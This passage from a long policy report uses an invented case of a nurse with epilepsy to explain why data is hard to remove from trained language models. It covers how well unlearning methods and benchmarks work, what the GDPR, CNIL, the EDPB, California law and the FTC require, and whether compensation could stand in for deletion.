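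In Khan and Sohel's experiment, the data came back when they compressed the adapters, the small sets of extra parameters on which they had done the unlearning, but not when they merged the adapters into the model first and then compressed everything to four bits. Their 8-bit results are hard to interpret, because even the methods that had forgotten nothing scored zero on the authors they were meant to forget. But other researchers have found the same kind of failure in other setups. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that reported recovery of up to 83% after 4-bit compression, though in the 2026 paper's own tests, accuracy on the forgotten material rose by only six or seven percentage points.

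Newer methods may do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on a benchmark that scores how closely a model's output matches the forgotten text. After 4-bit compression, the score for word-for-word memorisation stayed below 1 on text from books. On news articles, it rose from about 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for knowledge of their content rose from about 19 to 29. These results are fairly good, but probably less reassuring for people whose data was in news articles.

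### What the standard tests miss

Khan and Sohel took their invented authors from TOFU, one of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks. Researchers fine-tune a model on text about these authors, so they know exactly what to remove and need little compute to retrain a model without it for comparison. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the right answer as success, so a model that refused every question would score well.

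The MUSE benchmark, which uses books and news, compares the adjusted model with a retrained one to check for privacy leaks, but not to check for memorised text. RWKU tests what a model knows about famous people and has no retrained model for comparison. WMDP tests whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, which has little to do with deleting anyone's record.

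Even a good score can be misleading, because each benchmark checks only some of the ways a model can reveal information. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, asked models for the same forgotten information in different languages and scripts and found that forgetting varied substantially. A company that tests only in English could tell Ines that her data is gone while the chatbot still answers questions about her in Portuguese. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises the main benchmarks for testing only one output channel. An AI agent, which can use tools as well as chat, might leave Ines's epilepsy out of its answer but include it in a search query.

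According to *FAME* (2025), MUSE found that most methods only partly reduced memorisation and made models significantly worse on the data they were supposed to keep. But TOFU and MUSE both add the data to a finished model by fine-tuning, so their results are more relevant to Ines's chat than to her forum post. The post was included in the first and much larger stage of training, and researchers would have to retrain the model without the post, at enormous cost, to know what successful unlearning looked like.

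### Removing data and preventing an output

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from using the same word for the goal of removing the effect of particular training data from a model and the goal of stopping the model from producing certain outputs. They use "suppression" more broadly than this report does, to include retraining a model to avoid an answer as well as filtering its output.

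Suppressing an output can leave the information in the model's parameters, where it can affect other outputs. Even after data is removed, a model can arrive at the same output without it. For example, the developers of the image model CommonCanvas used only pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because the training data included people's own photographs with Mickey in them. Similarly, a retrained model that is given enough details about a person may correctly guess their health condition from what it learned about similar people.

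Which goal matters depends on Ines's complaint, and she may well have two. If she objects to the company using her words without asking, a filter doesn't help, because the company is still benefiting from them. If she is afraid that her employer will ask a chatbot about her, even perfect retraining might not help, because a colleague's post about her could still be in the data.

Imperfect methods can still prevent a lot of harm. *SoK* suggests that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses if the model no longer reproduces the information under expected conditions. Bogen and colleagues themselves think regulators should sometimes accept that a company took reasonable steps, even if the results are imperfect. This seems right for the fear that the employer will learn the information from a chatbot. A hospital manager is very unlikely to write special prompts to extract it, so a filter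 that blocks ordinary questions would remove most of the risk.

Suppression is a weaker response to the complaint that data was used without permission, and how well it works depends on who has the model. A company can keep a filter running on its own service, but not on a model that strangers have downloaded. Suppression can also block too much. A filter that stops every answer linking "Ines Duarte" with epilepsy will also hide the work of an epilepsy researcher with the same name.

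### What Ines could check for herself

Ines can turn off web search and ask the chatbot about herself in Portuguese and English, wording her questions in several ways. If it repeats an unusual detail that appears only in her post, her request has probably failed. If it gives no information about her, she has learned very little, because a differently worded question may still bring the information out. A general answer such as "she has epilepsy" isn't conclusive, since the model could have inferred it or guessed. She should opt out of training before she starts, because her questions could otherwise put her name and her epilepsy into the next model's training data.

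A person whose data was used for training can't run the tests that could tell her more about whether it was removed. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a Google Research test that checks whether an adjusted model is closer to a retrained model or to the original. Of the approximate methods tried, only training the model on random labels for the forgotten data passed. Fine-tuning on the remaining data, pruning parameters and a method called selective synaptic dampening all failed. Ribero warns that these were simplified versions of the methods, and Google hasn't yet validated the test on large language models. The test also needs a retrained model, and a company that had one could use it instead of the adjusted model.

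Other audits try to work out whether particular data was in the training set, but *SMI* (2026) argues that errors are unavoidable when this approach is used to check unlearning. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods and classed three, including gradient ascent, as impossible to audit without changes.

Ines could instead ask the company which method it used, which versions of the model it applied the method to, whether it tested the compressed version that users get, and which languages it tested in. She would have to trust its answers.

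### Which requests can a company meet?

If Ines asks, a company can delete her chat, post and photograph from its files and leave them out of future training. It can also remove the chat from a current model if it kept a copy of that model from before fine-tuning and repeats the fine-tuning without her data.

A company can partly meet a woman's request that its chatbot stop telling people about her epilepsy. Output suppression should work for ordinary questions on the company's own service, but it has gaps for other languages, indirect questions and AI agents. The company can also partly meet a request to remove a passage that the model has memorised. The fast methods make the model much less likely to reproduce the passage, but they tend to make it worse at other things, and the passage may come back if the model is compressed or trained further.

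No company can currently use a fast method to remove all of the forum post's influence from a large language model, or prove to Ines that it has done so. If she objects to the model having learned from her post at all, the company would have to retrain the model or retire it.

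## What does the law require when data cannot be deleted from a model?

Only retraining or retiring a model would remove everything it learned from Ines's post, and it is unclear whether European law lets her demand either. The GDPR gives her a right to have her personal data deleted, but regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. California's legislature has decided that a model can contain it, though the state's right to deletion excludes much of what AI companies collect. None of these laws entitles her to money in place of a deletion that a company can't carry out.

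### Erasure and objection

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their data erased on any of six grounds. Four could apply to Ines: the company no longer needs the data, she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, it processed the data unlawfully, or she has successfully objected to its processing. The other two cover data that the company has a legal duty to delete and data that an online service collected from a child. The company can refuse if it needs the data for purposes such as freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, legal claims, or research that the deletion would seriously impair.

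AI companies mostly rely on legitimate interest, so her objection is likely to matter most. Under Article 21, she has to give reasons relating to her own situation. A general dislike of AI probably wouldn't be enough, but a nurse's fear that her hospital will learn about her epilepsy might be. The French data protection authority, CNIL, gives two other examples in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024): compromising photographs, and things a person wrote online as a minor. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers.

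The company has a month to respond, or three if the requests are complex or numerous. If it can't tell which records are Ines's, it doesn't have to collect identifiers just to find out. But CNIL points out that she can supply a username or a photograph to help the company search. Anthropic's explanation that it doesn't link training data to individuals is therefore a reason to ask her for more information, but may not be enough to refuse her request.

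Article 17 contains no exception for deletions that are expensive or technically difficult. Its drafters let a company consider the available technology and the cost when it has published someone's data and must tell other companies to delete their copies, but they made no such allowance for deleting the company's own copy. A company that refuses to change its model therefore needs another argument, and the obvious one is that the model contains none of Ines's data.

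### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority accepted that argument for large language models in a discussion paper in July 2024. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them, and that fragments of a name don't identify anyone. It also thought extracting training data generally took too much effort to be a realistic risk. On this view, Ines can demand changes to what a chatbot tells people about her, but she has no rights over the model itself. Even if a company broke the law by training the model, using it could still be lawful. The authority later warned Meta's users that their data would stay in models for good, which is consistent with this view only if the data's influence remains in the models but the data itself does not.

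The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view five months later, after a request from the Irish authority. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two risks are both insignificant. One is that someone could extract data about a person in the training set from the model. The other is that a query could produce such data, on purpose or by accident.

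Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include how much money and time an attack would take, what else an attacker might know, and how the technology is developing. Authorities should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could do, so a company can't pass the test merely by filtering its chatbot's answers.

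Both risks must be insignificant "for any data subject", which makes the test very hard for a large model to pass. If a model has memorised a stranger's phone number but nobody could get anything about Ines out of it, the model isn't anonymous and the GDPR applies to it. But Ines may have nothing to erase, because the personal data in the model is about someone else. The test determines whether the GDPR covers a model, not what one person can demand under it.

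The experiments described earlier support the EDPB's view that models can contain personal data, since researchers have extracted names and other details from them. Hamburg's description fits most records better, because they leave nothing that anyone could recover. Courts have split over a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not itself a copy of the pictures in its training data.

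According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier violation doesn't make later use unlawful. If personal data remains in the model, authorities decide case by case whether the violation affects later use. A second company that deploys the model should check how the developer got the data. Authorities can fine the developer or order it to delete the data it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as the order is proportionate.

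### When a company should retrain

When Ines writes to a company whose model isn't anonymous, CNIL says the company may reply that it can't find her in the parameters, which CNIL expects will usually be true. The company must then tell her, if possible, what extra information would help find her. For generative models, CNIL recommends a set of test queries to check what the model has memorised about a person. If the queries find something, the company should show her examples. If they find nothing but the company can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

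CNIL recommends that a company retrain its model to erase data the model has memorised, provided the company still has the training data. The company should consider retraining whenever this would not disproportionately affect its own rights, in particular its freedom to conduct a business. Whether retraining is proportionate depends mostly on how sensitive the data is and what could happen to the person if the model disclosed it. The company can group erasure requests and retrain periodically, then provide the new version to its customers and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

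The sensitivity of Ines's epilepsy strengthens her claim, but a model is unlikely to repeat a single forum post. A regulator probably wouldn't order a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars for her alone. It could reasonably expect the company to leave her post out of the next model's training data, but the three-month limit allows little time to plan and train a leading model. When the French regulator announced its final recommendations in February 2025, it accepted that cost or practical difficulty could sometimes justify a refusal, and it was open to flexible timelines.

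When retraining depends on having the training data, a company that has deleted its dataset, perhaps to protect privacy, has a better excuse for not retraining its model. CNIL relies more on prevention. It recommends that companies wait a reasonable time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object first, and that companies scraping the web keep a list of people who don't want their data collected.

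### What companies do instead

When someone asks for their data to be erased, companies generally don't retrain the model. They delete the source data wherever they store it and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning and feedback, according to Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota defends this as the most honest response available because exclusion "can be guaranteed and audited today" and machine unlearning can't. Kota also argues that retraining would do little for one person's privacy because their influence is already spread across billions of parameters.

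The defence requires that the original training was lawful, that the request comes from a single person, and that tests show the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would consider a planned retraining.

This is a sensible policy for most records, but each condition is weaker than it looks. Each request comes from one person, so a company could refuse a million requests for the same reason, even though one retraining could satisfy them all. Ines can't see the memorisation tests or judge how thorough they were. The training may not have been lawful, because her post was about her health. A company also can't guarantee that her post will be excluded from its next model if it misses copies of the post or builds that model on the old one.

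CNIL and Kota might well agree about Ines's forum post, but CNIL expects a company to consider retraining and explain why it would be disproportionate, while Kota treats leaving the model unchanged as normal unless something has gone wrong. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested the companies' position in an enforcement case. Shrishak, who favours full retraining, would presumably reject that position.

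### Health data

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including health data. Companies need both a legal basis, such as legitimate interest, and one of the exceptions in Article 9. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It could apply to Ines's post, since she put it on an open forum herself, but the EDPB has cautioned that being publicly accessible isn't enough. The exception wouldn't apply to a colleague's post about her.

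Any company that collects billions of web pages will pick up some sensitive data, such as health data. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, suggest that companies may be able to rely on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The Court applied the ban on processing sensitive data to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A developer might get similar treatment for sensitive data it collects incidentally if it takes measures to avoid both collecting and spreading it.

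The EDPB's draft guidelines list precautions that include excluding websites that by their nature contain certain types of data. A patients' forum is an obvious candidate, so a company that followed the draft closely might never have collected Ines's post. But the guidelines aren't final, and they do nothing about models that companies have already trained.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU governments want the law to confirm that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025, in a new article in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, at first rejected the article. In April 2026, the news service Agence Europe headlined its report *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September the article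 was back, and on 21 October the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position that includes it as Article 88bis.

Companies already rely on legitimate interest, so the article's effect depends on how courts would read it. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects that companies will still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned. The Austrian privacy group noyb disagrees, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the text assumes a company's interest overrides people's rights, including the rights of people who have never used its products. noyb calls this "digital expropriation", a charge discussed in the next section.

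They also disagree about the right to object. The Commission's proposal would have let people object unconditionally, so Ines wouldn't have needed to give reasons. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), Europe's teachers' unions complained that a leaked September draft had dropped the Commission's protections on objecting. The October text refers to Article 21, which requires reasons. Cornelißen takes this to mean that the Article 21 right applies to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, while noyb argues that the reference adds nothing. For training based on legitimate interest, noyb seems to be right, because Article 21 already covers it. But the reference could help people whose data a company processes under a contract, where Article 21 doesn't currently apply.

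The part of the proposal most relevant to undeletable data is a new exception for sensitive data. As Cornelißen describes it, companies couldn't collect such data deliberately, but some could remain in a training set unintentionally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, also covered cases where deletion would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model.

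This exception would legally allow a company to suppress a model's outputs instead of deleting the data. Information about Ines's epilepsy could stay in the parameters as long as the chatbot didn't mention it. That might settle her fear that her employer will find out, but not her objection to the company using her words. The exception doesn't provide any payment for the data that remains.

The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states had opposed that change since February. But the Council also added an article on pseudonymised data, which is data with the direct identifiers removed. Such data wouldn't count as personal for a third party that can't work out who the people are. If a hospital sold pseudonymised patient records to an AI developer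 that couldn't identify Ines, she might have no rights against the developer.

Some governments wanted to go further. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), Germany proposed cutting the rights to information, correction and erasure that people have against AI companies. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany then voted against the October position, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's objections concerned other matters, such as trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

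None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and their camps were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The final text could be quite different. Ines's rights remain those in the current GDPR until a new law takes effect.

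### Private messages

Regulators have more power over data that a company hasn't trained on yet. The Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) covers agents that people connect to their email and messaging accounts. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages they obtained through these agents, but after talks with the regulator, they committed not to.

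The Data Protection Commission considers training on data that AI agents access through users' accounts a violation of the GDPR, partly because it affects people other than the account holder. If Ines told a colleague about her epilepsy by email and the colleague connected an agent to the account, a company could have trained on her message without her knowing that the agent existed, so she couldn't have objected. Several companies also agreed not to train on sensitive data such as health information, though talks on that continue. These commitments are not a formal decision, but the Commission says it will take action if necessary.

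### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the Act, took effect in January 2025. It clarifies that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it, which is close to the EDPB's position.

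But the Act covers less data than the GDPR. It excludes most information that a person has made available to the general public, and the right to deletion doesn't cover information that a business got from a source other than that person. If Ines lived in California, she could ask a company to delete her chat, and her request could extend to a model that can repeat it. Both exclusions would apply to her forum post, and her public photograph would probably be excluded too. The amendment also doesn't specify how a company should delete data from a model.

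The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, trained its technology on their photos, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and every model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos and videos. The FTC imposed similar terms on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over an app that collected children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

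These orders avoid the problem of working out which parameters a photograph changed, because the company has to delete all of them. They also discourage companies from breaking the law in the hope of keeping a valuable model. But the FTC imposes them for a company's misconduct, and nobody can get one by sending a deletion request. The cases have involved specialised products, and destroying a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be a far more drastic step. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation, so new deletion orders against leading developers seem unlikely for now.

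### Does anyone have to pay?

Under the GDPR, a company doesn't owe Ines compensation merely because it can't delete her data. Article 82 allows compensation for damage caused by a violation, but she would have to show both the violation and the damage. If a company lawfully rejects her objection because it has compelling grounds, or a regulator accepts that retraining would be disproportionate, there may be no violation, and she would get neither deletion nor compensation. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules, but the fines don't go to the people whose data the companies used.

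American regulators sometimes obtain money for consumers. In 2023, the FTC made Ring, Amazon's home camera company, pay $5.8 million for refunds over privacy violations and also delete models it had derived from unlawfully reviewed videos. The California Consumer Privacy Act doesn't let residents sue a company for refusing to delete their data, since its right to sue covers only certain data breaches.

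The Act allows something close to a retention payment, meaning money paid to a person for letting their data stay in a trained model. A business may offer people money for collecting, selling or retaining their personal information. It must get their consent, give them a good-faith estimate of what their data is worth and explain how it reached the figure. Businesses don't have to make such an offer, and a person who accepts can withdraw at any time. If the business had already trained a model on the data, it would still face the problem of deleting the data from the model.

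## Can money replace deletion, and what would it pay for?

The company that trained on Ines's forum post will probably never remove the post's influence from its current model, and it may not owe her anything for keeping it. Money could make up for some of what she might lose, such as wages if her hospital stops giving her shifts, but it can't remove the post's influence. How much the company should pay depends on what the payment is for. In the invented case below, the amount ranges from a few dollars to thousands on the same facts.

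### Permission or payment

Lawyers often describe the choice using terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). When two people's interests conflict, the law decides whose prevails, and the winner has an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can take or destroy it without the holder's permission if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets, though the holder can complain that the price is too low. The law can also make an entitlement inalienable, so that the holder can't sell it.

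All of these rules can apply to the same thing. A homeowner can turn down a private buyer, but the government can take the house if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner agreed to while drunk may be invalid.

Ines never had the full protection of a property rule, because the company didn't need her consent and she could only object. If the law made the company pay for keeping what the model learned from her, she would have the protection of a liability rule, but no say over the price. If the company neither deletes nor pays, she has neither protection. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when the law leaves an accident victim to bear the loss, it has in effect entitled the other party to cause it. Similarly, a company that can keep the influence of Ines's data for free is in effect entitled to it, even though Article 17 gives her a right to erasure.

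The law sometimes accepts payment in place of permission, for good reasons. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to build a park on land with 1,000 owners. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, and each of the town's 100,000 citizens would pay $100, so the park is worth $10 million and would cost the owners $8 million. If every owner must agree, the park may never open, because each has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. A price set by the government solves this, but it underpays an owner who loves the land and wouldn't sell for less than $12,000. Accidents are a clearer case, since a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. A company that trains on the open web has much the same difficulty negotiating with everyone who wrote it.

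Some politicians would strengthen permission instead by letting people own their data, as Andrew Yang proposed when he ran for US president. *Beyond Data Ownership* (Cofone, 2021) argues that these proposals amount to a property rule, and that a property rule alone would defeat its own purpose. Once a company has bought the data, it has little reason to prevent later harm, because that harm falls on the person who sold it. If Ines accepted $20 to let her post stay in the model and the company then switched off the filter that hides her epilepsy, it would owe her nothing more. Cofone would keep consent requirements but also let people sue for privacy harm even if the company has complied with data protection law. Ines could then seek compensation without a violation, which her current right to compensation requires.

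Ownership might also increase the trade in personal data, as Litman (2000) predicted in *Information Privacy Information Property*. Contreras (2019), writing about health information, feared that ownership would mainly enrich intermediaries. Schwartz, in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, is more sympathetic. He concludes that the risks don't justify banning the trade, but he would limit people's right to transfer their data. Solove notes in *Privacy as Property?* that people already trade their data away, and he expects that the law would have to restrict ownership heavily before ownership protected anyone.

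*Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared consent and liability in a simulation of Chinese hospitals selling data to AI firms. Total welfare was highest when the buyers were liable for harm, because they control what happens to the data after the sale. The result deserves little weight on its own, since the preference estimates came from language models instead of human respondents, and the sellers were hospitals, not patients. But the reasoning applies to Ines. Only the company that holds the model can filter, retrain or retire it, so it makes sense for the company to bear the cost if something goes wrong.

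### What a payment could measure

A court, regulator or company could base a payment on the harm the person suffered, the lowest payment the person would accept, the data's contribution to the model, or what the company saves by not removing the data.

Harm is what a person loses because their data is in the model. If Ines's hospital learns about her epilepsy from a chatbot and doesn't renew her contract, the harm includes her lost wages. It can also include distress, since the GDPR's right to compensation covers non-material damage. For most people the harm is probably zero, because nobody will extract anything about them.

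A reservation price is the lowest payment a person would accept for letting their data stay. It can reflect things a court might ignore, such as a strong dislike of the company. But only the person knows it, and people may exaggerate. Calabresi and Melamed observe that someone who has lost an arm can always plausibly deny that they would have sold it at the price offered. Ines could say the same about her post, and the company couldn't prove her wrong. Researchers have used surveys to try to get round this, with mixed success.

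Contribution is how much the data added to the model's performance, or to the money the model earns. Data valuation researchers have several methods for estimating it. Contribution doesn't depend on how private the data is, so a clear explanation of how to prune roses could be worth more than Ines's account of her first seizure.

Avoided cost is what the company saves by leaving the data in. If the company could remove the data cheaply, the avoided cost would be small, and the company should remove it. If no law would have required the company to retrain, the avoided cost is arguably zero, because the company hasn't escaped any obligation. Anyone who proposes this measure is therefore assuming that people had a right to retraining, or ought to have had one.

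### One company, several amounts

Suppose a company has trained a model on personal data from 10 million people. Retraining the model without any of that data would cost $200 million. The model makes $500 million a year in profit, and 100,000 people have asked for deletion.

Two of the measures need further assumptions. Suppose 1,000 people can prove that the model caused them losses averaging $20,000. Suppose also that 9 million people would let their data stay for $1, another 900,000 for $50, and the remaining 100,000 for $1,000. The table shows what the company would pay.

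| Basis of the payment | Who is eligible | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided cost | Everyone | $20 | $200 million |
| Avoided cost | Only people who asked for deletion | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Contribution, at a tenth of profit | Everyone | $5 a year | $50 million a year |
| Harm, as flat damages | Everyone | $100 | $1 billion |
| Harm, as proven losses | 1,000 people | $20,000 on average | $20 million |
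| Reservation price | Everyone | $1 to $1,000 | $154 million |

One retraining removes everyone's data, so by not retraining the company saves the same $200 million whether one person has asked for deletion or all 10 million have. Let C be the cost of retraining, N the number of people with data in the model, and s the informed share, meaning the fraction of people who know they have a deletion right and act on it. If the company pays only those who asked, each gets C/(sN). That is $2,000 at the 1% informed share used here and $200 at 10%. If only one person had asked, that person would get the whole $200 million, which is absurd. Dividing the money among all 10 million people avoids this, but then a person who has spent months trying to get a medical history deleted receives the same $20 as someone who has never thought about it.

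The $5 comes from an arbitrary decision to credit personal data with a tenth of the profit. The profit also depends on chips, engineers and data that isn't personal, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. The model might be worthless without anyone's personal data, but removing only Ines's would not change its profit. People could therefore claim a large share of the profit as a group but almost nothing individually. Because the $5 is paid annually, it would take four years to match the $20 that everyone gets under avoided cost, and companies replace most models sooner than that.

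Legislators can set flat damages because individual harm is hard to prove. In this example, paying $100 to each of 10 million people would cost the company twice its annual profit and 50 times the losses those people can prove. If retraining the model would excuse the company from paying, it would rather retrain than pay more than $20 per person. But it has that incentive only if enough people claim. If only the 100,000 who asked for deletion claim their $100, the company pays $10 million and keeps its model.

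The reservation prices add up to $46 million less than the cost of retraining, so in principle the company could pay each person their price and save the difference. In practice, it doesn't know each person's price. Paying everyone $20 would cost $46 million more than the reservation prices add up to, and a million people would still get less than they would have accepted. A flat payment that satisfied everyone would have to be $1,000 each, or $10 billion in total.

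Giving every person a veto wouldn't help either, because it would recreate the problem of the park with 10 million owners. A single refusal would force the company to retrain, so the company would save the $200 million only if everyone agreed. If it had already paid everyone else, the last person could demand almost $200 million. Everyone would want to be that person, so the negotiations would probably collapse.

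No single measure fits every complaint. If Ines loses her job because the chatbot revealed her epilepsy, the payment should cover the harm, and a share of the profit would be almost an insult. If she has suffered no harm but resents the company making money from her words, contribution fits better. Avoided cost makes most sense when the company failed to meet a valid request. Reservation price best measures what the data means to Ines, but it is also the hardest for the company to find out.

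### Objections to paying at all

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and many people think such rights shouldn't have a price. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) describe personal data as "rights-laden emanations of the person" and reject treating it as a commodity. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons why the law might forbid a sale. One that fits data well is that the sale may harm other people. If a colleague sold a company the right to use everything she had written about the ward, the sale would include information about Ines's epilepsy.

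This is a strong argument against letting companies buy people out of their rights in advance, but a much weaker one against paying for data that a model has already absorbed, because a ban on payment wouldn't get the data out. The GDPR already provides compensation for violations without putting the right itself up for sale. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues accept that using personal data in production raises unavoidable questions about who gets the proceeds, although they don't want a price to stand in for dignity. To keep payment from replacing her other rights, Ines should be able to take the money and still object to the next model, demand a filter on the current one, and sue if she suffers harm later.

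Companies might also see payment as a fee for ignoring the law. This fairly describes a liability rule, which lets someone take an entitlement if they pay for it. In the invented case, a company that collected the data unlawfully and paid $5 per person a year would keep 90% of its profit. If only a tenth of the people claimed, it would keep 99% and have a strong incentive to do it again.

The size of the payment should therefore depend on how the company got the data. If it acted lawfully, making it pay for harm encourages it to weigh that harm against the benefits. If it broke the law, the payment should at least take away what it gained, and regulators can add a fine. The FTC used similar reasoning to justify destroying models. According to the law firm Mintz, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, wrote that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms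 developed with it. Some people worry that payment would give companies a licence to infringe, but in Ines's case the alternative is a free licence, because the company keeps the influence of her data and pays nothing.

The fear that poor people will sell first is well founded when a company is buying new data. An offer of $20 is more tempting to someone who can't pay the electricity bill than to a surgeon. Calabresi and Melamed note that what people would pay for something depends on their wealth, and so does what they would accept. If companies paid each person the lowest price they would accept, the poorest people would tend to get the least for the same data. Industry-side critics of data ownership, such as the technology policy blog Project DISCO, also object that it would raise serious equity concerns.

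Paying for data that a model has already used doesn't tempt anyone to reveal anything, and a flat amount avoids paying poor people less. But if people had to waive their deletion right to get the money, those who needed $20 would sign, while those who didn't could wait for a retraining. This is another reason to make the payment unconditional. Forbidding payment would also affect the distribution of money because, as Calabresi and Melamed point out, a ban on selling something makes the people who would have sold it poorer.

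Ines also never dealt with the company that collected her forum post, so she had no chance to bargain. This is a strong objection to relying on a market, but a much weaker one to compensation, because the law can make a driver pay someone they hit even though the two never bargained.

Finding the people to pay is much harder. The company would have to work out who wrote each post, which would create the link between names and sensitive data that Anthropic avoids making. To pay Ines for her post about epilepsy, a company might need a file that identifies her as someone with epilepsy. For many people, being in such a file would be worse than not getting the $20. A company could instead pay into a collective fund, but someone would have to decide who benefits.

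### The charge of "digital expropriation"

In October 2026, noyb called Article 88bis, the proposed GDPR article on AI training, a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its criticism centers on people who never became customers. It objects that companies could use any personal data they manage to obtain, including chats and social media posts from decades ago, without asking. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said governments had agreed to take people's data and "feed it to AI companies for free".

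The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is in one way, because governments normally have to pay for a house they expropriate, and Article 88bis doesn't provide for any payment. But it also makes the proposal look too harsh, because the owner of an expropriated house loses it, while Ines still has her post. European law also doesn't treat personal data as property in the way it treats a house.

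Most of noyb's complaint is about consent and safeguards, although the word "expropriation" suggests that the missing element is money. A company could pay every European $20 and still use their data without permission. For someone who shares noyb's view, payment would at best supplement the right to refuse.

Supporters of the article want companies to be able to use data without consent, and a duty to pay would take away much of what they hope to gain. IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a letter that the Hungarian technology association signed with a dozen other groups, complains that European developers face "lengthy, costly, and uncertain assessments" of whether they can rely on legitimate interest. The letter argues that these assessments discourage small firms in particular from building AI in Europe. White reports that Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the wider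 package would lower compliance costs and make Europe more competitive.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) makes a more general case for free use. It argues that the law should protect training from liability where the benefits to society exceed the costs, including through rules that allow compatible uses of personal data. It treats infringement in a model's output as a separate issue. Under this approach, Ines wouldn't be compensated for a company's training on her post, but she might be if a chatbot exposed her.

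Identifying and paying people also costs money. If it cost $5 per person in the invented case, handling the 10 million payments would cost $50 million. That is more than the $46 million the company had left after meeting everyone's reservation price, so retraining would be cheaper.

The social benefit of training on personal data doesn't justify excusing companies from compensating people. Calabresi and Melamed call a change efficient if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Whether they should do so is a question of fairness. If training does far more good than harm, companies can afford to compensate people. The cost of making small payments is a better argument against compensation, but it applies to millions of $5 transfers, not to a single large contribution to a fund.

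noyb disputes the economic case as well. It argues that most EU companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete, so the benefits would go to American and Chinese firms. This is convincing for chats and social media posts, because the platforms that hold them are mostly foreign. It is less convincing for the open web, which a start-up in Prague can also scrape, although it will have far less computing power to train with. A payment based on a share of profit would at least spare a start-up that doesn't make one.

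### Remedies other than money

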